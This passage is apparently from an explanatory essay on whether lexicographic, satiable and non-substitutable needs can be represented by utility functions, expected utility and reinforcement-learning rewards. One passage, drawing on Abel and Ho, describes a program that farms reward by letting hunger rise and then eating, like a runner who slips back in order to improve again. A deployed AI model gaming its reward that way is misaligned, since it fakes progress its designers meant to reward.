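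Banerjee's *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (2018) extends Debreu's argument to many rules of this kind. The argument works whenever uncountably many levels of the first criterion each contain two options that the second criterion ranks differently. In one of the paper's examples, people compare the total amount of two goods and prefer a more even mixture when the totals are equal. They are willing to trade one good for the other, but the tie-break alone rules out a utility function. A tie-break doesn't rule one out if there are no ties, or if it always agrees with the first criterion.

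Instead of using the better-met need only to break ties, an engineer could add a small bonus for how well it is met. A utility function can represent this rule, but gains in the better-met need can then make up for small losses in the worse-met one.

### Enough water or not enough

Strict priority itself has a utility function if the household cares only whether its need is met. In that case, score 1 if it has enough water and 0 if it does not, and add

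x/(1 + x)

for x hours of films. This fraction is 0 with no films, 0.5 with one hour, 0.9 with nine and 0.999 with 999. It always rises but never reaches 1. A household with enough water and no films scores 1, and a household without enough water scores less than 1 however many films it watches.

This is exact strict priority. The ranking changes abruptly at the threshold, so it violates the assumption about small changes, but it needs only two intervals of utility numbers, one for households with enough water and one for the rest. The higher criterion, water, has to be coarse, but the hours of films can vary arbitrarily finely within each interval.

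The formula also works with more than two levels. If the household counts water in whole litres and always wants more, w + x/(1 + x) puts water strictly before films. For the thresholded lexicographic ordering of water, meals and films, with water and meals in whole units, a suitable function is

41 × min(w, 100) + min(m, 40) + x/(1 + x).

A litre of water is worth 41 points, and all the meals and films together are worth less than 41. Bundle B from the original example, with 100 litres, 40 meals and five hours of films, scores about 4,140.8. Bundle A, with 300 litres and 30 meals, scores 4,130, and bundle C, with 80 litres, 40 meals and six hours of films, scores about 3,320.9. The scores rank the bundles B, A, C, which matches the thresholded ordering.

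If water can vary continuously and every degree of shortfall matters, Debreu's proof applies again. The threshold makes all amounts above 100 litres tie, but there are still uncountably many amounts below it, even between 99 and 100 litres, and each needs its own interval. A threshold therefore doesn't make strict priority representable unless the household also ignores most differences below it.

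### Yes-or-no criteria as binary digits

Mandler's work on lexicographically ordered yes-or-no criteria explains why some of these rankings can be represented by a single number and others cannot. Suppose the household's criteria, in order of priority, are enough water, enough food, enough shelter and at least one hour of films. Each bundle gets a 1 for every criterion it meets and a 0 for every one it fails, and these digits form a binary number whose places are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1. A bundle that meets only the water criterion is 1000, or 8, while one that meets every criterion except water is 0111, or 7.

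A weighted sum with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 gives four yes-or-no needs strict priority, because each weight is one more than all the later weights combined. In strict-priority order, the 16 combinations of McCulloch's four wants correspond to the binary numbers from 15 down to 0. A planner could likewise give the ten tests in the Multidimensional Poverty Index a strict ranking by replacing their present weights with 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1.

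The list of criteria can even be endless, if the weights are 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on. The first weight, 1/3, is greater than all the later ones combined, which add up to 1/6. Weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would not work, because a bundle that met only the first criterion would tie with one that met every criterion except the first. Mandler proves that an endless sequence of criteria always has a utility function if each criterion has a finite number of levels, whether two or a thousand.

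Conversely, anyone with a utility function can turn it into a sequence of yes-or-no criteria by asking, for each fraction in turn, whether a bundle's utility is at least that high. In this sense, a utility number and an infinite sequence of binary digits can represent the same information.

A single number cannot represent strict priority when amounts are continuous. The household can ask whether it has at least 50 litres of water, then at least 75, then at least 62.5, and so on, but no finite number of yes-or-no questions can establish the exact amount. Under strict priority, all these questions come before the first question about films, so the answers about water leave no digits for films. The household that alternates between decimal places of water and food avoids this problem because only finitely many questions about water come before any question about food.

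A lexicographic ordering of water and films therefore needs two rows of digits, which Chipman's lists of numbers can provide. Mandler argues that two rows are a concise way to rank every point of a plane, so a ranking without a utility function is not necessarily complicated. Varma points out that some rankings cannot be represented even by an endless list of numbers.

It is also possible to fit both rows into one number of an unusual kind. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, extends the real numbers to include infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and every other fraction in that series. If ε is an infinitesimal, the utility of w litres and x hours is

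w + εx.

A million hours of films then add less utility than any real amount of water, however small. Debreu's result therefore holds for real numbers but not for every kind of number. But comparing two of Rizza's utilities means comparing the litres first and then the hours, so in practice each utility is still a list of two numbers.

### Does the proof matter for real quantities?

Any complete and transitive ranking of finitely or countably many options has a utility function. This result applies to amounts of water in practice, because shops sell whole bottles, meters have a smallest unit, and a computer can store only finitely many values.

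Fishburn proves this by assigning numbers to the options one at a time. The first option gets 0. Each later option gets a higher number than all the earlier ones if it is better than all of them, a lower number if it is worse than all of them, and the same number as any earlier option it ties with. Otherwise it gets a fraction between the numbers of the nearest earlier options above and below it, and such a fraction always exists.

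Debreu's proof therefore does not prevent an engineer from writing a utility function for a real household, but the function may need very large numbers. Suppose there are ten strictly ranked needs, each with 1,000 levels. The smallest gain in the first need must outweigh everything below it, so in a weighted sum it has to count 10²⁷ times as much as the smallest gain in the last. Mandler shows that distinguishing n ranks takes log₂ n yes-or-no criteria, rounded up. The 10³⁰ combinations here therefore need 100 binary digits, which are easy to write down, but an error in any one of them can change the ranking. Weights this far apart can also make it harder for a program to learn from them.

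Whether the function works also depends on how finely water is measured. Suppose the household uses w + x/(1 + x) with a meter that shows whole litres, then replaces it with one that shows tenths. 100 litres and no films scores 100, but 99.9 litres and nine hours of films scores 100.8, so the films now count for more than a tenth of a litre of water. An engineer can restore strict priority by multiplying w by 10, but a still finer meter would break it again. One function can cover every amount with a finite number of decimal places, because those amounts are countable, but the range of scores it leaves for films has to become smaller and smaller as the list of amounts goes on.

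The scores for 999 and 1,000 hours of films differ by only about one millionth, so a program that rounds scores to five decimal places would treat them as equal. When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the gaps between scores also matter, and the formula no longer guarantees strict priority for higher-ranked needs.

Coarse measurement also changes the rule, because the strict priority then depends on where the meter's divisions fall. If the meter rounds down to whole litres, 99.9 litres ties with 99.1, so one extra hour of films is enough to make up for the 0.8-litre difference, but no number of hours makes up for the 0.1-litre difference between 100 litres and 99.9.

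The household might prefer to ignore any difference of less than a litre, at any level of supply. Its preferences would then be inconsistent, like those of the government that ignored small increases in hunger. It would give up 0.6 litres for an hour of films and another 0.6 litres for a second hour, but would refuse to give up 1.2 litres for both. Its preferences among these three bundles form a cycle, which no utility function can represent, however few the options.

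Anyone who relies on the objection therefore has to fix the units of measurement in advance and accept arbitrary jumps between them. This is reasonable if the units have a meaning of their own, as when the measure is whether a household has a toilet. It is harder to defend for water or calories, where the size of the smallest unit usually depends on the measuring instrument.

The table lists the main cases, where w is litres of water, m is the number of meals and x is hours of films. Amounts vary continuously unless the table specifies whole units.

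| Rule | Representable? | Utility function, or reason there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Water is satiable, but films can make up for it | Yes | min(w, 100) + 15x |
| Water and food are non-substitutable | Yes | min(w/100, m/40) |
| The same, but the better-met need breaks ties | No | Each level of the minimum needs its own interval |
| Water has strict priority over films, and is either enough or not | Yes | 1 if w is at least 100, otherwise 0, plus x/(1 + x) |
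| Water has strict priority over films, in whole litres | Yes | w + x/(1 + x) |
| Thresholded ordering of water, meals and films, with whole litres and meals | Yes | 41 × min(w, 100) + min(m, 40) + x/(1 + x) |
| Thresholded ordering of water, meals and films, with any amount of water | No | Each amount below 100 litres needs its own interval |
| Plain lexicographic ordering of water and films | No | Each amount of water needs its own interval |
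| Endless sequence of yes-or-no criteria | Yes | Sum of 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and so on for the criteria met |
| Any complete and transitive ranking of countably many options | Yes | Number the options one at a time |

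## Does strict priority survive uncertainty?

The utility functions in the previous section rank outcomes that the household can be sure of. But a pipe may burst or a delivery may not arrive, so the household usually has to choose between gambles, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The standard way to rank gambles is by expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

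A formula that gives water strict priority when outcomes are certain can fail to do so when they are uncertain. One of the earlier formulas scores 1 for enough water and 0 for too little, plus x/(1 + x) for x hours of films. Suppose the household can have either enough water for certain and no films, or a 99 percent chance of enough water and nine hours of films either way. The first option scores 1. The second has an expected score of 0.99 + 0.9 = 1.89, so the household takes the risk. It would still choose the second option if the chance of enough water were only 11 percent.

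Having enough water scores one point, and no number of films is worth that much. But the chance of having enough water varies continuously, and one percentage point of that chance is worth only 0.01, less than 37 seconds of films. Scoring water at 1,000 instead of 1 would make the household much more careful, but in exchange for nine hours of films it would still accept a risk of just under 0.09 percent of not having enough water.

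### The axioms behind expected utility

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a person's choices between gambles amount to maximising expected utility. Shakerinava and colleagues state their four axioms formally. In words, they are:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: these comparisons are consistent, in the same sense as for certain outcomes.
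- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change their order. Someone who prefers a water filter to a radio also prefers a coin toss for the filter to a coin toss for the radio.
- Continuity: if A is preferred to B and B to C, some chance mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when some utility function's expected value ranks every gamble as the person does. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so squaring the utilities, for example, could reverse a choice between gambles.

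Continuity makes it possible to measure utility on one scale. Let A be enough water with films, B enough water without films, and C no water. If A has a utility of 1 and C has a utility of 0, the utility of B is the probability α at which the household is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability α and C otherwise.

If water has strict priority, no α makes the household indifferent between the gamble and B. For any α below 1, the gamble carries some risk of having no water, so the household prefers B. When α equals 1, the gamble is A, which the household prefers to B. The household's preferences therefore violate continuity.

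Strict priority satisfies the other three axioms. Suppose the household prefers the gamble with the higher chance of enough water, and compares expected film scores only if the chances are equal. It can compare any two gambles, and its preferences are transitive. Mixing each gamble with the same third one by coin toss halves the difference between their chances of enough water, but doesn't change which chance is higher or whether they are equal. The same is true of their expected film scores, so independence holds.

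Satiable and non-substitutable needs are compatible with all the axioms. For instance, the household can rank gambles by the expected value of min(w/100, m/40), the earlier score for water and meals.

### Hausner's vectors

Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity axiom in a paper published in the same 1954 book as Debreu's proof. He proved that anyone who satisfies the other three axioms still maximises expected utility, but the utility is a vector, and the person compares expected vectors lexicographically. In the opening example, the two options score (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.9), so the household keeps its water because 1 is greater than 0.99.

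Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, note that a choice with n possible outcomes never needs a vector of more than n − 1 numbers. With three outcomes, A, B and C, every gamble is a point in a triangle. Under ordinary expected utility, equally good gambles form parallel straight lines across the triangle. Under strict priority, gambles on the same line have the same chance of enough water, and a second utility ranks them. With infinitely many outcomes, the vector may have to be infinitely long.

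The second-level utilities are less definite than the first-level ones. Adding any multiple of the first utility to the second changes no choices, because the second matters only when options tie on the first. The utilities therefore don't set a rate of exchange between films and water. Blume and colleagues also describe an investor, from Chipman's work, who first minimises the chance of bankruptcy and then maximises expected wealth. The first utility is 0 for bankruptcy and 1 for everything else, and the second is wealth. Any preference that depends on whether a constraint is met can be represented this way.

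A vector also works better than a single utility of minus infinity for the worst outcome. Smith (*How to Model Lexical Priority*, 2025) describes a doctor choosing between three medicines that cure a fatal disease but have a 20 percent, 1 percent and one in 100 million chance of causing a fatal reaction. If death has a utility of minus infinity, any chance of it makes the expected utility minus infinity, so all three medicines are equally bad. If death instead counts as −1 in the first number of a vector, the medicines score −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001 on that number, and the doctor chooses the third.

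### Is it irrational to violate continuity?

Hausner's theorem shows that strict priority is coherent in the sense that the household can compare all its options, its preferences never run in a circle, and an event that affects two options equally does not change their order. Critics who call strict priority irrational have to show that rationality requires continuity.

One argument for such a requirement is a money pump, a series of trades in which people who violate it pay for something they could have kept for free. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could start with A, pay for each of three trades, and end up with A again and less money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) finds compelling arguments of this kind for the other axioms, but only an "almost" money pump for continuity.

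Suppose someone offers to remove a one-in-a-billion risk to the household's water for the price of an hour of films, and the household accepts. It would pay the same to remove a risk of one in a trillion, or any smaller risk, so the seller can collect a fixed sum for doing almost nothing. But the household gets a slightly safer supply for its money, so it does not end up with just what it had at the start minus the payment. Gustafsson calls it fanatical to pay any amount for any improvement in the odds, but concedes that an infinite difference in value might justify it. This argument against strict priority is compelling only if such differences are irrational, which defenders of strict priority deny.

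Critics of continuity can also cite the opinion, reported by Blume and colleagues, that economists adopted it largely for mathematical convenience. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called a different axiom, completeness, "very dubious". McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) showed in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* that a more general vector representation exists without either axiom.

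### One chance in a hundred million

Coherent preferences can still lead to absurd choices. In Smith's example, a friend has a headache, and a short drive to buy painkillers carries a one-in-100-million risk of killing someone. The first number in the vector counts deaths and the second counts headaches, so driving scores (−0.00000001, 0) and staying at home scores (0, −1). Staying at home is better because its first number is higher, and it would still be better if the painkillers could cure a million headaches.

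If survival has strict priority, no pleasure justifies even a one-in-a-hundred-million added risk of death. Lower wants matter only when two options give exactly the same chance of survival, which hardly ever happens. Econlib's *Morality, Prudence, Desire* gives the economists' version of this swamping objection, in which someone with a strict preference for a long life would have to spend all their time and money on protecting themselves.

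Satiability does not solve the problem, because a satiable need for water may come with an insatiable need for a secure supply of it. Even a household with 100 litres of water can always make its supply a little safer with a second tank, a spare filter or a stronger pipe.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, shows that the objection also applies to goods people want to create. Suppose a donor holds that one artistic masterpiece is worth more than any improvement in lives that are barely worth living. Training anyone as an artist has some chance of producing a masterpiece, so the donor should give everything to art schools and nothing to poverty relief.

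Ordinary expected utility may also give implausible weight to small probabilities of astronomically good or bad outcomes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes. But it does so only when the stakes are enormous, whereas strict priority does so even for a tiny chance of losing one litre of water.

### Refusing every risk

A defender of strict priority can accept this result, perhaps only for the worst harms. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* takes this approach to catastrophes such as severe climate change. This limit helps if most choices don't affect the probability of a catastrophe at all. But if a car journey changes the chance of a climate catastrophe even slightly, that change outweighs every other reason for or against the journey.

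A rule against intending harm could allow no risk of violation and still leave people free to do most things, if they could be certain of their own intentions. Huemer doubts that they can, and points out that they would still be unsure whether a person they meant to harm was innocent. Either way, strict priority for needs would not leave people this freedom, because they cannot make themselves certain of having water or surviving the week.

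Swamping is also not a problem when the higher criterion takes the lower one into account. In an earlier book, Huemer ranked morality above prudence and prudence above desire, because a sound moral judgement has already weighed the person's own interests. Econlib describes this ordering as convincing, although economists are usually suspicious of strict rankings. But this exception doesn't cover a household that ranks water above films, because its measure of how much water it has doesn't take films into account.

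### Treating a small risk as none

Defenders of strict priority can instead treat a need as secure once the chance of meeting it is high enough, say 99.9 percent. The household may then accept a 0.1 percent risk of not meeting the need in exchange for films. Engineers get a similar effect with slack, a fixed amount of the higher-priority objective that the household may give up for a lower one.

The trouble is that small risks add up. If the household takes a thousand separate risks of 0.1 percent, each is acceptable on its own, but the chance that at least one goes wrong is

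1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

A rule that allows each choice on its own therefore leads to a 63 percent chance of disaster. Huemer argues that this violates a plausible principle: if it is right to do A whether or not one does B, and right to do B whether or not one does A, then it is right to do both.

A limit on single choices also violates independence. Suppose the household can choose between a certain supply of water with no films and a 99.9 percent chance of water with five hours of films. Both options meet the limit, so it chooses the one with films. Now suppose a coin toss will first decide whether there is any water at all. The chances of water fall to 50 percent and 49.95 percent. Both are below the limit, so the household chooses the higher chance and gives up the films, although the toss affects both options equally. The household might then pay to swap the films for the safer supply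 before the toss, and pay to swap back if the toss goes well. Accepting this reply means giving up independence, which is one of the axioms that make Hausner's preferences coherent and one for which Gustafsson does find a compelling money pump.

The household could instead apply the limit to all its choices together, but then a single risk of 0.1 percent would reach the limit, and the household could never take another. The results are even stranger for governments. Huemer imagines a country that wants to avoid punishing innocent people and convicts only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the limit. Over millions of trials, the combined risk will almost certainly exceed the limit, so the country would not be allowed to have a criminal justice system. If each jury counts only its own past verdicts, one jury might need to be 95 percent sure of guilt and another 99 percent, because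 the second had already convicted someone who might have been innocent.

A planner might limit the risk to each person rather than the total risk. Huemer tests this rule with a limit of 10 percent. In his example, a soldier can end a war in either of two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent civilian, or let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. Each civilian in the ten cities faces a 10 percent risk, so the rule forbids shooting the man but allows destroying a city.

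### Which risks are small enough to ignore?

Lee-Stronach (2017), in *Moral priorities under risk*, proposes ignoring very improbable outcomes. This allows the drive to the pharmacy while still forbidding us to accept a certain death to relieve any number of headaches. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls the general strategy "discounting" and notes that it solves many stubborn problems.

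The result, however, depends on how people divide the outcomes. In an example adapted from Smith, someone picks a painkiller at random from 100 million pills, ten of which are poisonous, and ignores any outcome less likely than one in 50 million. The chance of picking a poisonous pill is one in ten million, which is too high to ignore. But if each poisonous pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in 100 million, and the person can ignore all ten. If each harmless pill also counts separately, the person ignores every possible outcome and has no basis for a decision.

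Lee-Stronach avoids this last result by ignoring outcomes only if they are improbable compared with the most likely one. Smith shows that dividing outcomes more finely can still change which action comes out best. He proposes ignoring abnormal outcomes instead, meaning those that would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive with a sober driver and a seemingly sound car would need one, such as faulty brakes. Picking a poisonous pill at random would not, even if we count the poisonous pills as separate outcomes.

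This makes the verdicts stable, but it means that the drive is acceptable and picking a pill is not, even if both have the same chance of killing someone. Smith also holds that "X or Y" is only as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two. So if a crash on each of a thousand drives is abnormal enough to ignore, a crash on at least one of them is too. With a risk of 0.1 percent per drive, people could ignore a 63 percent chance of a death. His rule no longer approves each drive while forbidding the series, but only because it approves the series as well.

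### Strict priority only between certain outcomes

*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach 2019) argues that defenders of absolute priorities can answer their critics with orthodox expected utility theory. A single utility function is enough if the total value of the lower goods has a ceiling, as the value of films does under x/(1 + x). Smith illustrates this by scoring one headache at −1, two at −1.5, three at −1.75 and so on towards −2, and a death at −2, so that no number of headaches is as bad as a death.

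All four axioms hold, and small risks no longer outweigh everything else. But the scores now determine how much risk is acceptable, and these scores allow far too much. A 99 percent chance of a death scores −1.98, which is better than the score of about −1.98438 for seven certain headaches. If a death scored −2,000,000, preventing any number of headaches would not justify a risk of death above one in a million. Smith's main objection is that a ceiling places different values on different people's well-being, since the hundredth person's headache counts for almost nothing.

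### Giving up strict priority

Huemer prefers to give up strict priority altogether. If violating a requirement with certainty has a finite weight W, a probability p of violating it has the weight p × W. A household can then give survival a very large weight and still accept small risks for minor pleasures. For example, if it gives a death the same weight as a billion lost hours of films, a one-in-100-million risk of death has the same weight as ten lost hours. The household would take that risk for eleven hours of films but not for nine.

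The pharmacy example shows that a finite weight is hard to avoid. If 100 million people each take the same drive to cure one headache, on average one person will die. Anyone who approves of every drive, and thinks the drives are as good together as they are separately, accepts one expected death in exchange for curing 100 million headaches. Defenders of strict priority must either forbid the single drive or deny that approval of each drive carries over to all of them together.

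Huemer says it is unclear what evidence supports absolute priorities rather than very heavy weights. Many philosophers would cite the judgement that no number of headaches is as bad as a death, which Judith Jarvis Thomson called "obviously true". But this judgement compares outcomes that are certain to happen, and it also fits a single utility function that caps the total badness of headaches below that of a death. Strict priority between gambles requires the further judgement that a one-in-100-million risk of death is worse than any number of headaches, which far fewer people believe.

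## Can a reward added up over time express ranked and satiable needs?

A utility function can score the household's whole week. Engineers usually give a learning program a reward at every step instead, and the reward for Tuesday evening normally depends only on the state and action that evening. This is a tighter restriction than having to use a single number. Depending on what the state records, the rewards can therefore fail to express a need that a utility function represents easily.

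### Is reward enough?

In 2021 Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed the reward-is-enough hypothesis, that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. *Scalar reward is not enough* establishes from their text that they meant a scalar reward. Their best argument is that a simple reward can call for complicated behaviour. In an example that Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley quote in a post on the Alignment Forum, a program earns one point for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may have to understand tides, build tools, persuade people to help and set up a company. Silver and colleagues accept that a program may have several objectives, but hold that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of them, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regard methods with several rewards as answers to special cases, which a solution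 to the general problem would also cover.

Peter Vamplew and eleven co-authors reply that a list of rewards is the general case, since a single reward is a list with one entry. They also point out that weighted sums can never select some good compromises. Suppose the household has three plans for the week, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for water and food. If it needs both, it should choose the third plan. With a weight of a on water and b on food, the third plan scores 4(a + b), but the higher-scoring of the other two always gets at least 5(a + b), so no choice of weights makes the third plan win.

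Vamplew and his co-authors also argue that a total doesn't show how much of it came from water, so a program that receives only the total has to learn from new rewards whenever the household's priorities change. A program that keeps separate records can recombine them at once. They add that evolution selects for reproduction alone, but animals have separate drives for food, water and social contact. An animal has to respond to pain immediately but can leave hunger for hours or days, and they conclude that no single signal could combine the two.

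The two sides are closer than they sound. Vamplew and colleagues report that after a talk on multi-objective learning in 2015, Sutton said that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". But Vamplew and colleagues accept that a program with several rewards must combine them before it can act. They want the program to do this after it has learned the total for each objective, whereas Silver and colleagues would let the engineer do it beforehand. The three plans also rule out only weighted sums, so a single number can still select the third plan. Scoring each plan by the need it meets less well gives 0, 0 and 4.

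The reward-is-enough hypothesis is about where intelligence comes from, while Sutton's older reward hypothesis is about which goals a reward can express. A program rewarded for collecting pebbles could become extremely capable, but that would not help an engineer who wanted it to keep a household supplied with water.

### A meal when hungry and a meal when full

Suppose the engineer gives a reward of one point for every meal. The fourth meal of the evening then adds as much reward as the first, so a program with unlimited food never has a reason to stop eating. Cutting the reward to half a point does not help, because it still does not depend on how much the household has already eaten.

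Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, make the reward depend on the state of the body. Each bodily variable, such as glucose or temperature, has a set point. If hᵢ is the present level of variable i and hᵢ* is its set point, the "drive" is a measure of the body's distance from all the set points:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

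The numbers n and m determine how much worse large deviations are than small ones. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive. With n = 4, m = 2 and only one need, the drive is the square of the shortfall. The table shows an example in which someone starts three meals short.

| Meal | Meals short before | Meals short after | Fixed reward | Fall in drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
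| First | 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 − 4 = 5 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Fourth | 0 | One too many | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The fourth meal earns a penalty because it overshoots the set point. Penalising excess suits food, salt and body temperature, but extra water in a tank does no harm. For such goods, the engineer can penalise only shortfalls. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires et al., 2025) analyses this variant. The fourth meal then earns neither a reward nor a penalty, so the need is satiable.

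The engineer has to add the shortfall to the state. Otherwise dinner for a hungry person and dinner for a full one look identical and must get the same reward. For a weekly threshold such as 40 meals, the state needs a running total of meals and the day of the week. Ávila Pires and co-authors call such a running total a stock, and find that their general method for goals that depend on a stock produces exactly the reward that Keramati and Gutkin had designed for hunger.

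The reward also requires an accurate estimate of how each action changes the shortfall. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals judge from taste how far food or water will reduce a need, because digestion is too slow to tell them. In one experiment they describe, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Both routes relieved thirst, since animals that received different mixtures of the two stopped after the same total amount. According to the theory, animals also like saccharin, which has no calories, because its taste makes them overestimate how much it will reduce their hunger. A program that estimated nutrition from the weight of a meal could make a similar mistake.

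An engineer who rewards a program when its hunger falls must also penalise it when its hunger rises. Otherwise, the program can earn points indefinitely by skipping meals and then eating. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a runner preparing for a marathon who wants to improve on the previous day's time. Unless the runner also dislikes getting slower, the best strategy is to improve, slip back and improve again.

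Even with matching penalties, a plain sum of these rewards is flawed because it depends only on the starting and final levels of hunger. Suppose two households start two meals short. One makes up the shortfall on Monday and then eats normally, so its drive falls from 4 to 0 and stays there. The other eats too little until Wednesday, and its drive goes from 4 to 9, then 16, then 0. The first household's rewards are 4, 0 and 0. The second's are −5, −7 and 16, which also add up to 4 because the intermediate values cancel.

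Discounting breaks the tie. With γ = 0.9, the first household's return is still 4, but the second's is −5 − 6.3 + 12.96 = 1.66. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with any discounting of this kind, the policy that maximizes discounted reward also minimizes the discounted sum of drives. They offer this as a reason why animals discount the future. An engineer can break the tie more simply by subtracting the drive itself every evening. The first household then scores 0 and the second −25, with no discounting.

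### Several drives in one number

The same formula covers several needs. Someone three meals short and not thirsty has a drive of 9, and the next meal earns 5 points. If the same person is also three units short of water, the drive is √(81 + 81), or about 12.7. The next meal reduces it to √(16 + 81), or about 9.8, and earns only 2.9 points. Keramati and Gutkin compare this effect, in which thirst makes food less rewarding, with findings that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour and that a lack of calcium reduces animals' appetite for phosphorus.

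The formula gives neither need strict priority, even when thirst seems to come before hunger. A person who is three meals short and not thirsty has the same drive as one who is two meals short and about 2.84 units short of water. When a person is short of both, a smaller shortfall in one can offset a larger shortfall in the other. Surplus water can't offset hunger, because water beyond the set point never lowers the drive. The needs are therefore non-substitutable in the sense used so far, but an engineer who also wants to forbid trade-offs between shortfalls would have to score only the worse-met need.

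Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, accept that having many drives does not rule out a scalar reward. A fixed drive function combines the drives into one number, and if their relative importance changes with circumstances, the engineer can include those circumstances in the state. This is a good answer to the argument from pain and hunger, because pain can carry a heavy weight in states where the body is in danger and no weight in others.

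Hamidi and Deacon think the difficulty lies in the form of a drive, because bodily variables have lethal limits and an animal has to keep each one above a minimum rather than push it as high as possible. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget". A reward can easily reflect a limit on the body's actual condition, since a program that dies collects nothing afterwards. A limit on average risk is harder to express as a reward, because whether one dangerous trip is acceptable depends on how likely the animal was to make it and on the risks it runs elsewhere. Constrained MDPs represent goals with this kind of limit, and such goals can violate the independence axiom.

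### The axioms behind a reward

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Michael Bowling and three co-authors, works out exactly which goals a reward can express. It starts from preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is the full record of what a program has observed and done. If these preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility, some utility function u scores every history. An engineer can then reward each step with the change it makes:

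reward = u(history including the new step) − u(history before it)

Suppose the household scores its week by the worse-met need, min(w/100, m/40), with w litres of water and m meals, and each day's reward is the increase in that score. On Monday it gets 50 litres and no food, so the score stays at 0 and there is no reward. On Tuesday it gets 20 meals, which raises the score to 0.5. Another 20 meals on Wednesday bring no reward, because water is now the worse-met need. On Thursday it gets the other 50 litres and receives the remaining 0.5. A sum of rewards can thus express non-substitutable needs, even though a fixed reward per litre and per meal could not.

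This formula also resolves a practical objection. Vamplew and colleagues consider a program that has to reach a threshold on one objective and then maximise another. They argue that it must receive no reward until the episode ends, because its total on the first objective may reach the threshold and then fall below it again. But if the engineer rewards each change in the score, the program receives its points immediately and loses them if the total falls back. Without discounting, the final sum is the same either way.

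The cost is that each reward may depend on everything that has happened since the start. Engineers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. For this, Bowling and his co-authors add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take any step t and any two possible futures, A and B. The axiom requires that putting t in front of both futures multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1, and that this factor is the same for every pair of futures:

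u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The paper states the axiom purely in terms of preferences. If γ(t) is 1, for instance, a person facing a coin toss between two futures does not mind which one begins with the extra step t. Either way, they have the same chance of going through t, and delaying the better future does not reduce its value.

The main theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) for every step such that

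u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every history h. A factor of 1 at every step gives a plain sum, a constant factor below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a factor of 0 means that nothing later counts. The rewards are fixed except for their unit. In one of the paper's examples, a designer wants an autonomous taxi to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If the designer's preferences satisfy the axioms, a single reward exists however many objectives there are, and the paper includes an algorithm for constructing it.

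A satiable need violates the fifth axiom if the record of each step is too coarse. Suppose one dinner, worth 10 points, is enough for the evening, and a film is worth 15. Let t be the step "ate dinner". Before t, a future with a dinner is worth 10 points more than an empty one. After t, another dinner adds nothing, so the factor γ(t) must be 0. But a future with a film is worth 15 points more than an empty one both before and after t, so γ(t) must also be 1, which is a contradiction.

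The engineer can fix this by recording "ate dinner while hungry" and "ate dinner while full" as different steps, with rewards of 10 and 0. A factor of 1 then works for every step. Two dinners in a row while hungry would total 20 points, but that never happens if one dinner is enough to satisfy hunger.

The designer can also keep the record. Bowling et al. let the designer observe more than the program does and calculate rewards from those observations. The rewards are then correct, but a program with no information about hunger still cannot take hunger into account when deciding whether to cook.

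Recording more in the state does not help a scalar reward express strict priority among needs, because strict priority still violates the continuity axiom. Rewards with several dimensions can express more goals than scalar rewards, but Bowling and his co-authors note that each of these extra goals violates at least one of the axioms.

### One errand in the morning, one in the evening

A simple failure occurs when a household needs both water and food, in any order, but can fetch only one at a time. It can fetch either one in the morning, and either one again in the evening. The state records only whether it is morning or evening.

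| Policy | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Water, then food | a + d | Yes |
| Food, then water | b + c | Yes |
| Water both times | a + c | No |
| Food both times | b + d | No |

Here a and b are the rewards for fetching water and food in the morning, and c and d are the rewards for fetching them in the evening. The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of rewards can make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. Discounting the evening rewards doesn't change this.

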